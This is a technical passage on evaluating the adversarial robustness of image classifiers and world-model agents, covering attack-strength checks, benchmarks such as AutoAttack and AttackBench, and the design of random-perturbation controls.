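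Certification gives a lower limit on robust accuracy by proving, for a given input, that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST network with a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. Its designers' own attack left an accuracy of 96.38%, and a stronger set of attacks left 93.96%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Few networks have such narrow limits. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), certified defences were still less robust than adversarial training in 2022. For most networks the tester has only the upper limit, and how close it is to the true robust accuracy depends on how good the attack was.

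Five checks, roughly in order of effort, show whether an attack was too weak:

| Check | Sign of a weak attack |
|---|---|
| The loss has levelled off | it is still rising at the last step |
| More steps and restarts change nothing | accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds them |
| Several losses agree | one loss leaves much lower accuracy than another |
| A gradient-free attack finds nothing new | it succeeds on images where PGD failed |
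| An attack built for this defence also fails | the tester ran only standard attacks, or left out part of the defence |

### Whether the search has finished

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues quantify the first check. They record the best loss reached so far at each step and divide its improvement over the last ten steps by its improvement over the whole run. A result of 1% or more means the attack stopped too early. For example, if the best loss rose from 0.2 to 2.2 during a run and 0.05 of that increase came in the last ten steps, the result is 2.5%, so the attack needs more steps.

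A flat curve does not prove that the attack found the maximum, because PGD may be cycling, as it did in the two-variable example. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes, its loss tended to level off below Auto-PGD's. The tester therefore has to vary the step size and add restarts even when the curve is flat.

Beyond some point, extending the same search barely lowers the measured robust accuracy. The designers of one CIFAR-10 defence ran 200 steps of PGD from each of 180 starting points, or 36,000 steps per image, and reported 52.81% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein's set of attacks, which needs much less computation, left 52.84%. Such close agreement between different searches is good evidence that neither stopped too early.

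An attack can find an adversarial example and then discard it, and no convergence check detects this. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries returned the last point of the run even when only an earlier point had fooled the network. They measured the effect on k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. For 23% of the images in the original test of that defence, PGD had found an adversarial example but returned a later point that did not fool the network.

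### Other losses and a search without gradients

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, automates the third and fourth checks. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run;
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest successful perturbation, again with nine target labels;
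- Square Attack, the random search described earlier, with 5,000 queries.

Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. These are the robust accuracies for four CIFAR-10 defences at about 8/255:

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon's group | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
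| Pang's group | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan's group | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The first row shows a sound evaluation. The three gradient-based attacks gave nearly the same result, and on 10,000 test images the other three attacks together succeeded on only one image that targeted DLR had missed. In the second row, a tester who used only cross-entropy would have judged a completely vulnerable network almost perfectly robust. In the last row, FAB never fooled the network, and the attack without gradients did best.

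Across 49 models, targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model. But on handwritten digits, Square Attack by itself beat all three gradient-based attacks on eight of nine models. On one of these, the MNIST network from Mądry's group, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it to 90.57%. Testing with gradient-based attacks alone is therefore not enough, though this result does not refute the group's conjecture about PGD, which covers only attacks that use gradients.

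For all but one of the 49 models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Researchers still use AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, runs it on 1,024 images per model and presents it as a response to the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which call for converged, diverse and adapted attacks. However, AutoAttack uses the same settings for every model, so its attacks are not adapted to the one being tested. Its creators, Croce and Hein, recommend it as a minimum test.

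RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 models at the time and gave both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack for each. Both figures are upper limits on the model's true robust accuracy, so the lower one is the better one to quote. RobustBench also flags a model if its accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks, which is one of the signs of a faulty gradient listed earlier.

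### An attack built for the defence

Standard attacks may work poorly on a new defence because their default settings were tuned on older ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore asks designers to work out what could defeat their particular defence, and then to try it. The attacker knows the whole algorithm, and the defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. Random numbers generated anew for each input meet this standard, but a fixed secret vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

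By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an attack adapted to it, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover a variety of ideas, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' attacks and stayed close to plain gradient steps on a well-chosen loss. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adapting an attack to a defence cannot be automated.

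Pintor and colleagues provide a direct comparison of automatic and adapted attacks. They repeated the original tests of several defences, ran Auto-PGD with two losses, and then repaired each original test by hand. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images:

| Defence | Fault in the original test | Original | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | gradient rounded to zero | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
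| k-winners-take-all | erratic gradient, last point returned | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random transformations | one random draw per step | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | too few steps, tiny gradients | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | attack made without the JPEG step | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | too few steps, search caught in the "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

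The fourth and sixth defences include a detector that can reject an input. DLR did far worse than cross-entropy on both, though it had done better than cross-entropy in the AutoAttack tests. A loss that was reliable on ordinary classifiers can fail when the output has an extra "reject" option.

In the JPEG row, the attack left out part of the defence. The perturbations fooled the network without compression but failed against the real system on 78% of the images. A tester can look for this pattern whenever an attack runs on a simplified copy of the target.

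Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD with no limit on the perturbation against six more recent defences, five of them from RobustBench. It failed on at least two of ten images for every model, although an unlimited attacker can always succeed. They conclude that the published evaluations of these models are unreliable. The result is a reason to try adapted attacks, but it doesn't fully support their conclusion, since a search that gets stuck far from the original image can still work well within 8/255. They also acknowledge that a run that triggers none of their warnings may still miss a better attack.

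### Planting a known weakness

A tester who does not know whether an adversarial example exists cannot tell a robust network from a bad attack. Zimmermann and colleagues remove that uncertainty by building a network with a weakness they put there themselves:

1. Draw random points around a clean image, some well inside the budget and some exactly on its edge.
2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer.
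3. Train a new last layer to separate the clean image and the inner points from the edge points, without a single error.
4. Run the original attack on the network with this new last layer.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so an attack that finds none has missed examples that exist. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. The tester also tries random points, about as many as the attack made queries. If random points succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is strong.

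Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, most of which others had already broken, and it flagged the original attack for eleven of them. One attack passed the test on only 4% of images. Its code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Freezing those statistics and taking 75 steps instead of 20 raised the pass rate to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. Another defence included a detector, which the original attack had ignored. A new attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

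The two faulty evaluations that passed show the limits of the method. One attack used the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the mistake on images the network had already misclassified. The planted network always classifies the clean image correctly, so this fault never appears in the test. In the other evaluation, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Conversely, improved attacks on four defences failed the test even though they had broken the defences. The true accuracy of those defences may be lower still.

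The same idea works for an attack on an encoder. The tester chooses a perturbation within the budget, computes the latent of the perturbed image, and makes that latent the target of a new PGD run, so a distance of zero is achievable. If PGD stops at, say, half the starting distance, the search is too weak to support any claim that other targets are unreachable. A perturbation saved from an earlier attack gives a better target than a random one, which may barely move the latent.

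### Distance from the best known result

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. For each image they took the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found. The resulting robustness curve reaches zero at some budget ε₀. With A for the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀, and ρ for clean accuracy, an attack's optimality is

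(ρε₀ − A_attack) ÷ (ρε₀ − A_best).

Suppose the smallest known adversarial perturbations for five images are 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8 grey levels, and the network classifies all five unperturbed images correctly. Then ε₀ is 8, and A_best is the mean of the five perturbations, 4.8. Another attack needs 3, 4, 5 and 8 levels for the first four images and fails on the fifth, which counts as 8. Its area is the mean of these five values, 5.6, so its optimality is (8 − 5.6)/(8 − 4.8) = 75%.

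On CIFAR-10 under L∞, Auto-PGD scored 97.5% and its targeted version 97.6%, while FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% on average, which is a reason to run several. But the score measures how close an attack comes to the best result in the collection, and that result is only an upper limit. If a defence hindered all the attacks equally, they would all score well.

Scores often differed more between implementations of the same attack than between attacks. On ImageNet under L∞, one library's Auto-PGD scored 97% and the original code 39.1%. The library used DLR by default and the original used cross-entropy, so readers can judge little about an attack's strength from its name unless they also know its loss and code version. Under a different norm, another library's Auto-PGD scored 26% and the original 90.9%, because the library's version made five restarts by default and used up its computation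 before trying smaller budgets.

### Equal compute

Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes alike. That limit buys very different numbers of steps:

| Attack | Passes per step | Steps within 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 2 | 1,000 |
| PGD, ten restarts | 2 | 100 per run |
| PGD with the gradient averaged over 20 random draws | 40 | 50 |
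| SPSA with 64 probes | 128 | 15 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 2,000 |

Attacks that use the same number of passes can also take different amounts of time, so a comparison should report both. In the CIFAR-10 tests under L∞, the original Auto-PGD code used about 1,530 passes per image and took 712 seconds, while one version of PGD used 1,990 and took 282 seconds.

SDM, the attack by Liu and colleagues described earlier, illustrates how much room is left after the number of steps is equal. Every single attack in this table had 500 steps at 8/255 against the same type of CIFAR-10 network, defended either by ordinary adversarial training or by a variant called MART. The figures are success rates over all test images:

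| Attack | Adversarial training | MART |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% |
| Margin-based attack | 56.28% | 53.70% |
| Auto-PGD | 57.28% | 49.37% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% |
| AutoAttack (more steps) | 58.70% | 55.10% |
| AutoAttack with SDM replacing Auto-PGD | 59.02% | 55.35% |

SDM outperforms the other single attacks, but the comparison favours it. Liu and colleagues chose how to divide SDM's steps into stages by testing on these same networks and defences. They split Auto-PGD's 500 steps into ten separate runs of 50, although Auto-PGD reaches higher losses in one long run. Auto-PGD's results also stay close to those of PGD on both defences, which suggests that it used cross-entropy. Using a margin loss for Auto-PGD would have made the comparison fairer. The order changes at larger perturbation budgets. At 16/255, Auto-PGD succeeded on 92.93% of images and SDM on 92.63%.

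The case for SDM is stronger when computation is limited. With only ten steps, it fooled the first network on 56.87% of images, slightly more than PGD did in 500. Averaged over eight combinations of data set and defence, it was 0.25 points behind AutoAttack while using 15% to 20% of the computation. On one large ImageNet model, SDM took 3.12 hours to attack all the images, while AutoAttack took 112 hours and did 0.2 points better. A tester could run SDM first, then use AutoAttack only on the images where SDM failed.

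### Automated search over attack settings

Testing an agent takes more computation than testing a classifier, because each choice of attack settings must be tested over whole episodes. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice for world-model agents. It searches over the type of attack, the number of steps and restarts, and the budget ε, starting from settings that worked on tasks where the agent's latents behaved similarly. A small language model then generates new settings based on the results so far, and the system repeats the most promising trials with more episodes.

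Guo and colleagues compared it with random search on DreamerV3, the agent that CIVA also targeted. The score is the reward lost, divided by the size of the clean reward plus one:

| | Random search | WMAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 0.446 | 1.034 |
| The same without *Private Eye* | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| 20 control tasks | 0.352 | 0.682 |
| Minutes, Atari | 73 | 106 |
| Minutes, control tasks | 59 | 120 |

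One game, *Private Eye*, scored 7.146 and raised the Atari average. A score can exceed 1 when the attacked agent ends with a negative reward. WMAttack still leads without that game, but part of its lead may come from larger perturbations instead of better search. In 14 games its winning setting allowed perturbations of 20/255 or more, and in six of those it exceeded the stated maximum of 20/255. On those 14 games, WMAttack averaged 0.81 and random search averaged 0.35. On the 11 games where WMAttack's winning setting allowed 10/255 or less, excluding *Private Eye*, the averages were 0.76 and 0.49. Guo and colleagues do not report the perturbation budgets selected for random search, so this comparison cannot fully separate the two effects.

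The control tasks give cleaner evidence on this point, because every winning setting there used 10/255. But WMAttack took twice as long on them, and random search might have narrowed the gap if given the same time. The type of attack also mattered. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy won in 17 of 26 Atari games, while FAB won on 14 of the 20 control tasks.

To measure robustness at a particular perturbation budget ε, the tester has to fix ε first, let the search choose everything else, and give each method the same amount of time. A search that can also change ε finds damaging attacks, but it does not measure robustness at any particular ε.

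## Why a random change of the same size does so little

A successful attack may do harm because of the perturbation's direction or simply because of its size. To find out which, testers try random perturbations of the same size, which usually do far less damage. Much of that gap follows arithmetically from the number of inputs, and it appears in almost any function that depends on many pixels.

### One loss and many inputs

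If the loss is linear over the whole allowed region, with input gradient g, the best perturbation under an L∞ budget of ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, as in the three-weight example.

Now let a coin toss decide each sign, so that every δᵢ is +ε or −ε with equal probability. Each input contributes gᵢδᵢ to the gain, an amount that averages zero and has a variance of ε²gᵢ². Variances of independent terms add up, so the total gain averages zero and has a standard deviation of

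ε√(g₁² + g₂² + …) = ε‖g‖₂.

The attack therefore gains ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ standard deviations. This ratio does not depend on ε or on the overall size of the gradient, only on how evenly the gradient spreads over the inputs. If its entries look like draws from a normal distribution around zero, their average absolute value is √(2/π), or 0.80, times their root mean square, and the ratio is about √(2d/π). For a 224 × 224 colour image, with d = 150,528, the calculation gives:

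| Gradient entries | Best gain ÷ standard deviation of a random gain |
|---|---|
| All the same size | 388 |
| Normally distributed | 310 |
| Laplace-distributed (more very small and very large entries) | 274 |
| Normally distributed in 1% of inputs, zero elsewhere | 31 |
| Zero except in one input | 1 |

In the last row, half of all random sign patterns do as well as the attack. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) use the same case in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* to show that the gap can vanish. But ratios in the hundreds are normal for a gradient that covers the whole image, because a generic dense direction has an L1 norm of the order of √d times its L2 norm (*The Fourth Quadrant*, 2026). A tester can compute the ratio for a real gradient with one backward pass.

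Trying many random perturbations hardly helps. The random gain is close to normally distributed, so the best of 1,000 draws gains about 3.2 standard deviations on average, and the best of a million gains about 4.9. If the attack gains 310 standard deviations, the best of 1,000 draws achieves about 1% of that. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent terms strays far from its mean, puts the chance that a single draw gains even a tenth as much as the attack below one in 10²⁰⁸.

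With three inputs, a random change works much better. The weights 2, −1 and 0.5 give a ratio of 3.5/2.29, or 1.5. At ε = 0.3, one of the eight sign patterns flips the label, and the next best leaves the score at 0.15. A random draw therefore has a one in eight chance of success, and ten draws contain at least one success 74% of the time.

Larger noise does not close the gap either. At a ratio of 310, random signs would need 310 grey levels to match an attack of one grey level, which is more than the whole pixel range. Noise at twice the attack's budget still leaves a ratio of 155. (Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε is weaker again than random signs, by a factor of √3.)

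### A latent with fewer dimensions than the image

An encoder outputs a vector, so the damage is the distance that vector moves. If we again assume that the encoder is linear over the budget, δ moves the latent by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian, with k rows and d columns. The encoder responds to at most k independent directions in the input, which are at right angles to each other. The singular values of J, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_k, are the factors by which it stretches them.

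Under an L2 budget of ε, the best perturbation lies along the most stretched direction and moves the latent by εs₁. A random perturbation of length ε divides its squared length evenly among all d dimensions on average, so it puts ε²/d along each of the k directions. The average squared movement of the latent is

(ε²/d)(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²) ≤ (ε²/d)·k·s₁²,

because no term exceeds s₁². Taking square roots, a typical random perturbation moves the latent by at most εs₁√(k/d), where "typical" means the root mean square. The best perturbation therefore moves it at least √(d/k) times as far.

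For LeWorldModel's encoder, d/k is 150,528/192, or 784, so the minimum ratio for a linear encoder of that shape is 28. In the small encoder with three inputs and two outputs, the minimum is 1.22 and the actual ratio is 1.48.

The ratio is at its minimum only if all k singular values are equal. If they fell off as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the ratio would be 303 for LeWorldModel's dimensions. It can never exceed √d, which is 388 here. *JIVE* (2026) reports that the leading singular values of two image generators decay rapidly, and uses this to explain why random perturbations generally did not change the generated image meaningfully. In LeWorldModel, Bhosikar and colleagues count only about 101 active latent dimensions. If the encoder responded only in those dimensions, the minimum would rise to 39.

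Trying many random perturbations and keeping the best one helps even less here than it does for a single loss. With 192 equal singular values, the distance a random perturbation moves the latent varies by only about 5% from draw to draw, and the best of 1,000 draws moves it about 17% further than a typical one.

An encoder that copies 192 pixel values and ignores the rest is not fragile in any ordinary sense, since its latent never moves further than the image does. Its ratio is still exactly 28, because 99.87% of a random perturbation's squared length falls on pixel values that the encoder ignores. Dimension reduction alone guarantees a large L2 ratio in any linear encoder, so a ratio of 28, or even 100, does not show that a network is unusually fragile. Showing that requires a reference distance, such as the distance between unrelated scenes.

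The guarantee is weaker for L∞ budgets. With the copying encoder, every pattern of random signs moves the latent exactly as far as the best perturbation does, so the ratio is 1. But if the most stretched direction covers the whole image and has normally distributed entries, the ratio is at least 0.80√(d/k), or about 22 for LeWorldModel's dimensions.

### The gap in real classifiers

Real networks are nonlinear, so these figures need checking against measurements. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) theoretically separated robustness to random noise from robustness to attacks for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the theory to nonlinear classifiers and tested it on deep networks.

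In one experiment, researchers searched for the shortest L2 perturbation that changed each image's label, then repeated the search within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. About m/d of the gradient's squared length lies in such a subspace, so for a linear classifier the confined perturbation has to be about √(d/m) times as long. With m = 1, the attacker has a single random direction, and the factor is √d.

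The table shows the measured factor divided by the predicted one, averaged over 1,000 images per network. A value of 1 means the linear prediction was exact.

| Network and data | m = d/4 | m = d/36 | m = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker needs, and even this longer perturbation may be too small to see.

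These measurements go no lower than 1% of the dimensions, about 1,500 for an ImageNet picture, so they do not test the full √d gap for a single random direction. The effect of a single direction is also much less predictable, because the direction may be almost perpendicular to the gradient. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the effect of a single random direction with one photograph of a cauliflower. The random noise that made VGG-F label it "artichoke" was clearly visible, while a perturbation chosen within ten random dimensions was much less visible.

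Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant in their formula using a linear classifier of handwritten digits. With that same constant, the formula also predicted how much uniform noise could be added to 200 photographs before VGG-19 changed its label for 1.5% of the noisy copies. It also predicted that coarse rounding would do little harm, since rounding errors behave much like uniform noise. Most ImageNet photographs did keep their VGG-19 label after quantisation to 3 bits, even though this visibly damages a picture.

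### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Conversely, the same geometry implies that a network that misclassifies even a few inputs when random noise is added probably has an adversarial example close by. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculated how close it is in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

Take a linear classifier and an image at L2 distance D from the decision boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The share of noisy copies that land on the wrong side is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

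D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The number of inputs, d, affects only the length of the noise, which is about σ√d. With three inputs, the length is 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

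Ford and colleagues tested this formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most. Its nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

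In one of their examples, the formula roughly predicts the distance to one error but misses a much closer one. With σ = 0.08, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph were labelled "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an image labelled "indri" at only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would have been labelled "indri", so that error probably belongs to a small or curved region that noise rarely hits.

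A related result for noisy images does not require a linear classifier. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. For a given μ, a flat boundary is the most robust shape. The five networks the group tested were already close to this limit, so making noisy images much harder to attack would require a much lower error rate on them. The theorem does not give this guarantee for the clean image.

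A network that makes no errors on noisy inputs is not necessarily robust. In the linear model, if the nearest error is at distance 0.5, noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error in only one noisy copy in 3.5 million, so a test with 1,000 copies would almost certainly find none.

Tests in noise can still expose a false claim of robustness. Several ImageNet defences that only hid the gradient, including JPEG compression and random resizing, did no better in Gaussian noise than an undefended network. But a network that is more robust to attacks may not do better in noise. The MNIST network from Mądry's group resists small L∞ perturbations partly by thresholding the input pixels to black or white. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

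### Where the linear picture fails

Curvature starts to matter at a smaller ε for random noise than for an attack. When each input moves by ε in a random direction, curvature changes the loss by an average of ½ε² times the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input. If these derivatives mostly share a sign, their effects accumulate, while the gradient's effects mostly cancel. Suppose every gradient entry has size a and each of these second derivatives equals h. The gradient then changes the loss by about εa√d and curvature changes it by ½ε²hd. The two are equal at ε = 2a/(h√d). For a 224 × 224 colour image, the slope along each input has changed by only 0.5% at that point. The loss can therefore be almost linear in each input while noise changes it far more than the gradient alone predicts.

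The theory of Fawzi and colleagues holds only if the decision boundary is flat enough, and this condition becomes stricter as the perturbation becomes more random. If the perturbation is confined to a random subspace with 1% of an ImageNet picture's dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature has to be at least about 550 times the distance from the image to the boundary. For a single random direction, which may lie almost exactly at right angles to the gradient, the radius has to be at least about 800 million times that distance. The group estimated from two-dimensional slices that real networks' boundaries are flat enough for subspaces with 0.1% of the dimensions, which is still about 150 dimensions.

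Large movements of a latent can also leave the region where one Jacobian describes the encoder. Bhosikar and colleagues moved the block in LeWorldModel's scenes and compared the direction the latent moved with the direction predicted from a tiny shift. The cosine between them was at least 0.90 for shifts of 2 to 4 pixels, but 0.65 at 16 pixels and 0.28 at 32. The latent followed a much straighter path when the pushing agent moved, with a cosine of about 0.88 out to 16 pixels. An attack that imitates a large move of the block probably follows a similarly curved path, so the Jacobian at the clean image is a poor guide to how far the attack can move the latent.

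**Saturation** makes the measured ratio too small. As the block moves further, LeWorldModel's latent distance levels off near 19.7 units, the distance between unrelated scenes. If 19.7 were the maximum and noise moved the latent by 1 unit, the measured ratio could not exceed 19.7, even though the linear minimum is 28. Success rates saturate too. Once an attack fools a classifier on every image, a larger budget can raise only the noise's success rate.

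In other cases the gap is larger than the number of dimensions can explain. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) studies batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values across a batch of inputs, in networks whose input is a 2 × 2 matrix. With four input values, a linear map can stretch the direction it stretches most by at most twice as much as a typical random one. But for a constructed pair of inputs, the ratio of output distance to input distance grew exponentially with the number of layers, while for random pairs of nearby inputs it stayed almost constant. The researchers chose the weights to produce this effect, and the constructed pair also lies in a different place from the random pairs, so the experiment shows that such a gap can occur but not how often it does.

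Changing the image resolution tests whether the number of inputs explains the vulnerability of ordinary networks. If a linear classifier tolerated the same noise per pixel at every resolution, its nearest error would stay at the same L2 distance. The mean squared error of the smallest successful perturbation would then fall 39-fold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 images, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. For the most robust networks in each test, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured falls ranging from about 6-fold on photographs of food to over 20-fold on pictures from ten image generators. For an undefended ResNet-50 on the generated pictures, the fall was 132-fold. The number of inputs cannot account for such different results, and they conclude that high-dimensional geometry alone may not fully explain why networks are vulnerable.

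The effect of noise also depends on its structure. Soleymani and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on images with several kinds of random noise, all of equal L2 length before clipping. Noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel did much more harm than noise that changed only the strengths of patterns already present in the image. The linear calculations apply to noise that is equally likely to point in any direction. Under the same linear approximation, noise confined to the image's existing patterns would have less effect if the gradient lay mostly outside those patterns.

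## Designing and reading a random-direction control

A random-direction control is the comparison just described, between an attack and random perturbations of the same size. If the random ones do little damage, the tester concludes that the attack's direction did the harm. This conclusion rests on five premises, and each can fail:

| Premise | An example that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The random perturbation is as large as the attack's | Both have the same ε, but the noise has a shorter L2 length |
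| It enters at the same place | The attack alters every camera frame and the noise alters one |
| It acts on the same inputs | The attack's figure covers only images where it worked, and the noise's figure covers all images |
| Chance alone chose its direction | The noise is smooth, or falls mostly on pixels that the network ignores |
| It does little damage | The tester tried three draws, and harmful ones are rare |

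"Direction" covers everything about a perturbation except its length, including which pixels change, in what pattern and with which signs. A plain noise control cannot separate the effects of these properties, so the tester also needs more specific controls.

### Matching the size

Testers often draw each noise value uniformly between −ε and ε. This gives the noise the same L∞ budget as the attack but a smaller L2 length. Each noise value has a mean square of ε²/3, so noise over d values has an L2 length of about ε√(d/3), or 58% of the ε√d length of an attack that moves every value by ε. This difference hardly matters if the attack does a hundred times more damage than the noise, but it can change the conclusion if the noise does half as much damage as the attack.

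Random signs avoid the problem, because every value moves by exactly ε. They may be slightly longer than the attack, which usually moves some pixels by less than ε, but the extra length makes the control stricter. Doubling ε for uniform noise also works. The noise is then about 15% longer than the longest possible attack, and noise of this kind had a negligible effect on LeWorldModel's planner in tests by Bhosikar and colleagues. The most exact method is to scale the noise to the measured L2 length of each image's attack. Some pixels may then move by more than ε, which is acceptable because the control does not have to stay within the attacker's budget.

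The tester should measure the lengths of the attack's perturbation and the random noise after clipping and rounding. Suppose that 80% of the values in an image are pure black. Random signs would lower half of those values, but clipping cancels these changes, so the noise loses 40% of its squared length and 23% of its length. It is better to restore the length by scaling the noise up than by making every black pixel brighter, which would give the noise a pattern.

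Two attacks with the same budget can also produce perturbations of different sizes. To account for this, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* records the size of each successful perturbation and reruns the other attack on the same image with that size as its budget. A tester who needs a smaller attack for a comparison should likewise rerun it with a smaller budget. When the paper limited how much any single value could change, attacks kept within the limit throughout the search succeeded up to 88 percentage points more often than finished perturbations clipped to it.

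A control that uses only one noise size can miss a threshold above which accuracy drops sharply. Soleymani and colleagues found that networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate in weak noise and then failed abruptly as the noise grew, while similar networks without batch normalisation declined more gradually. Testing several noise sizes shows whether the chosen size lies just below such a drop.

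### How many draws, and which one to report

If N independent draws on one input are all harmless, the share of harmful directions could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/N), at 95% confidence. That is 63% for three draws, 31% for eight, 6% for 50 and 1% for 300. Several draws on each of many inputs give a better estimate of the average share across inputs, but the tester should calculate the confidence interval from the number of inputs, because draws on the same input tend to give similar results.

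The average over random draws measures how harmful a typical perturbation of this size is, while the best of N draws measures what an attacker could achieve by guessing N times. PGD with five runs of 100 steps visits about 500 points and keeps the best one, so the matching control for the search draws 500 random perturbations and keeps the one with the highest loss. Comparing an attack's best restart with the average draw mixes the effect of direction with the effect of many tries.

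### Controls that keep more of the attack

| Control | What it keeps from the attack | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | the L∞ budget, and nearly the L2 length | any change this large does harm |
| Shuffled pixels | every individual change, in new positions | the mix of large and small changes does harm |
| Noise with the same spatial frequencies | the L2 length and the coarseness of the pattern | any texture this coarse or fine does harm |
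| Random flips of the attack's signs | the size of the change at each pixel | changing these particular pixels does harm |
| A perturbation made for another input | the general structure of an attack | anything that resembles an attack does harm |
| A random orthogonal direction | the L2 length | a chance overlap with the attack does harm |
| Untargeted PGD | the budget and the optimisation | general damage produces the chosen result |

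To make noise with the same spatial frequencies as the perturbation, the tester splits the perturbation into waves with a Fourier transform, shifts each wave by a random amount without changing its strength, and adds the waves up again. This control is useful because the structure of noise can greatly affect how much harm it does, even when its length is the same, as Soleymani and colleagues found on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

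Some of these controls are equivalent when an L∞ attack moves every pixel to the edge of the budget. Every change then has size ε, so flipping signs at random is the same as drawing random signs, and shuffling the changes differs only in preserving how many are positive and how many are negative. The controls differ more for L2 attacks, which often concentrate their changes on part of the image.

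The attack's direction may still matter even if a perturbation made for another image also does harm, because the two images may share part of the harmful direction. Showing that the harmful direction depends on the image requires a perturbation that works on its own image but fails on others.

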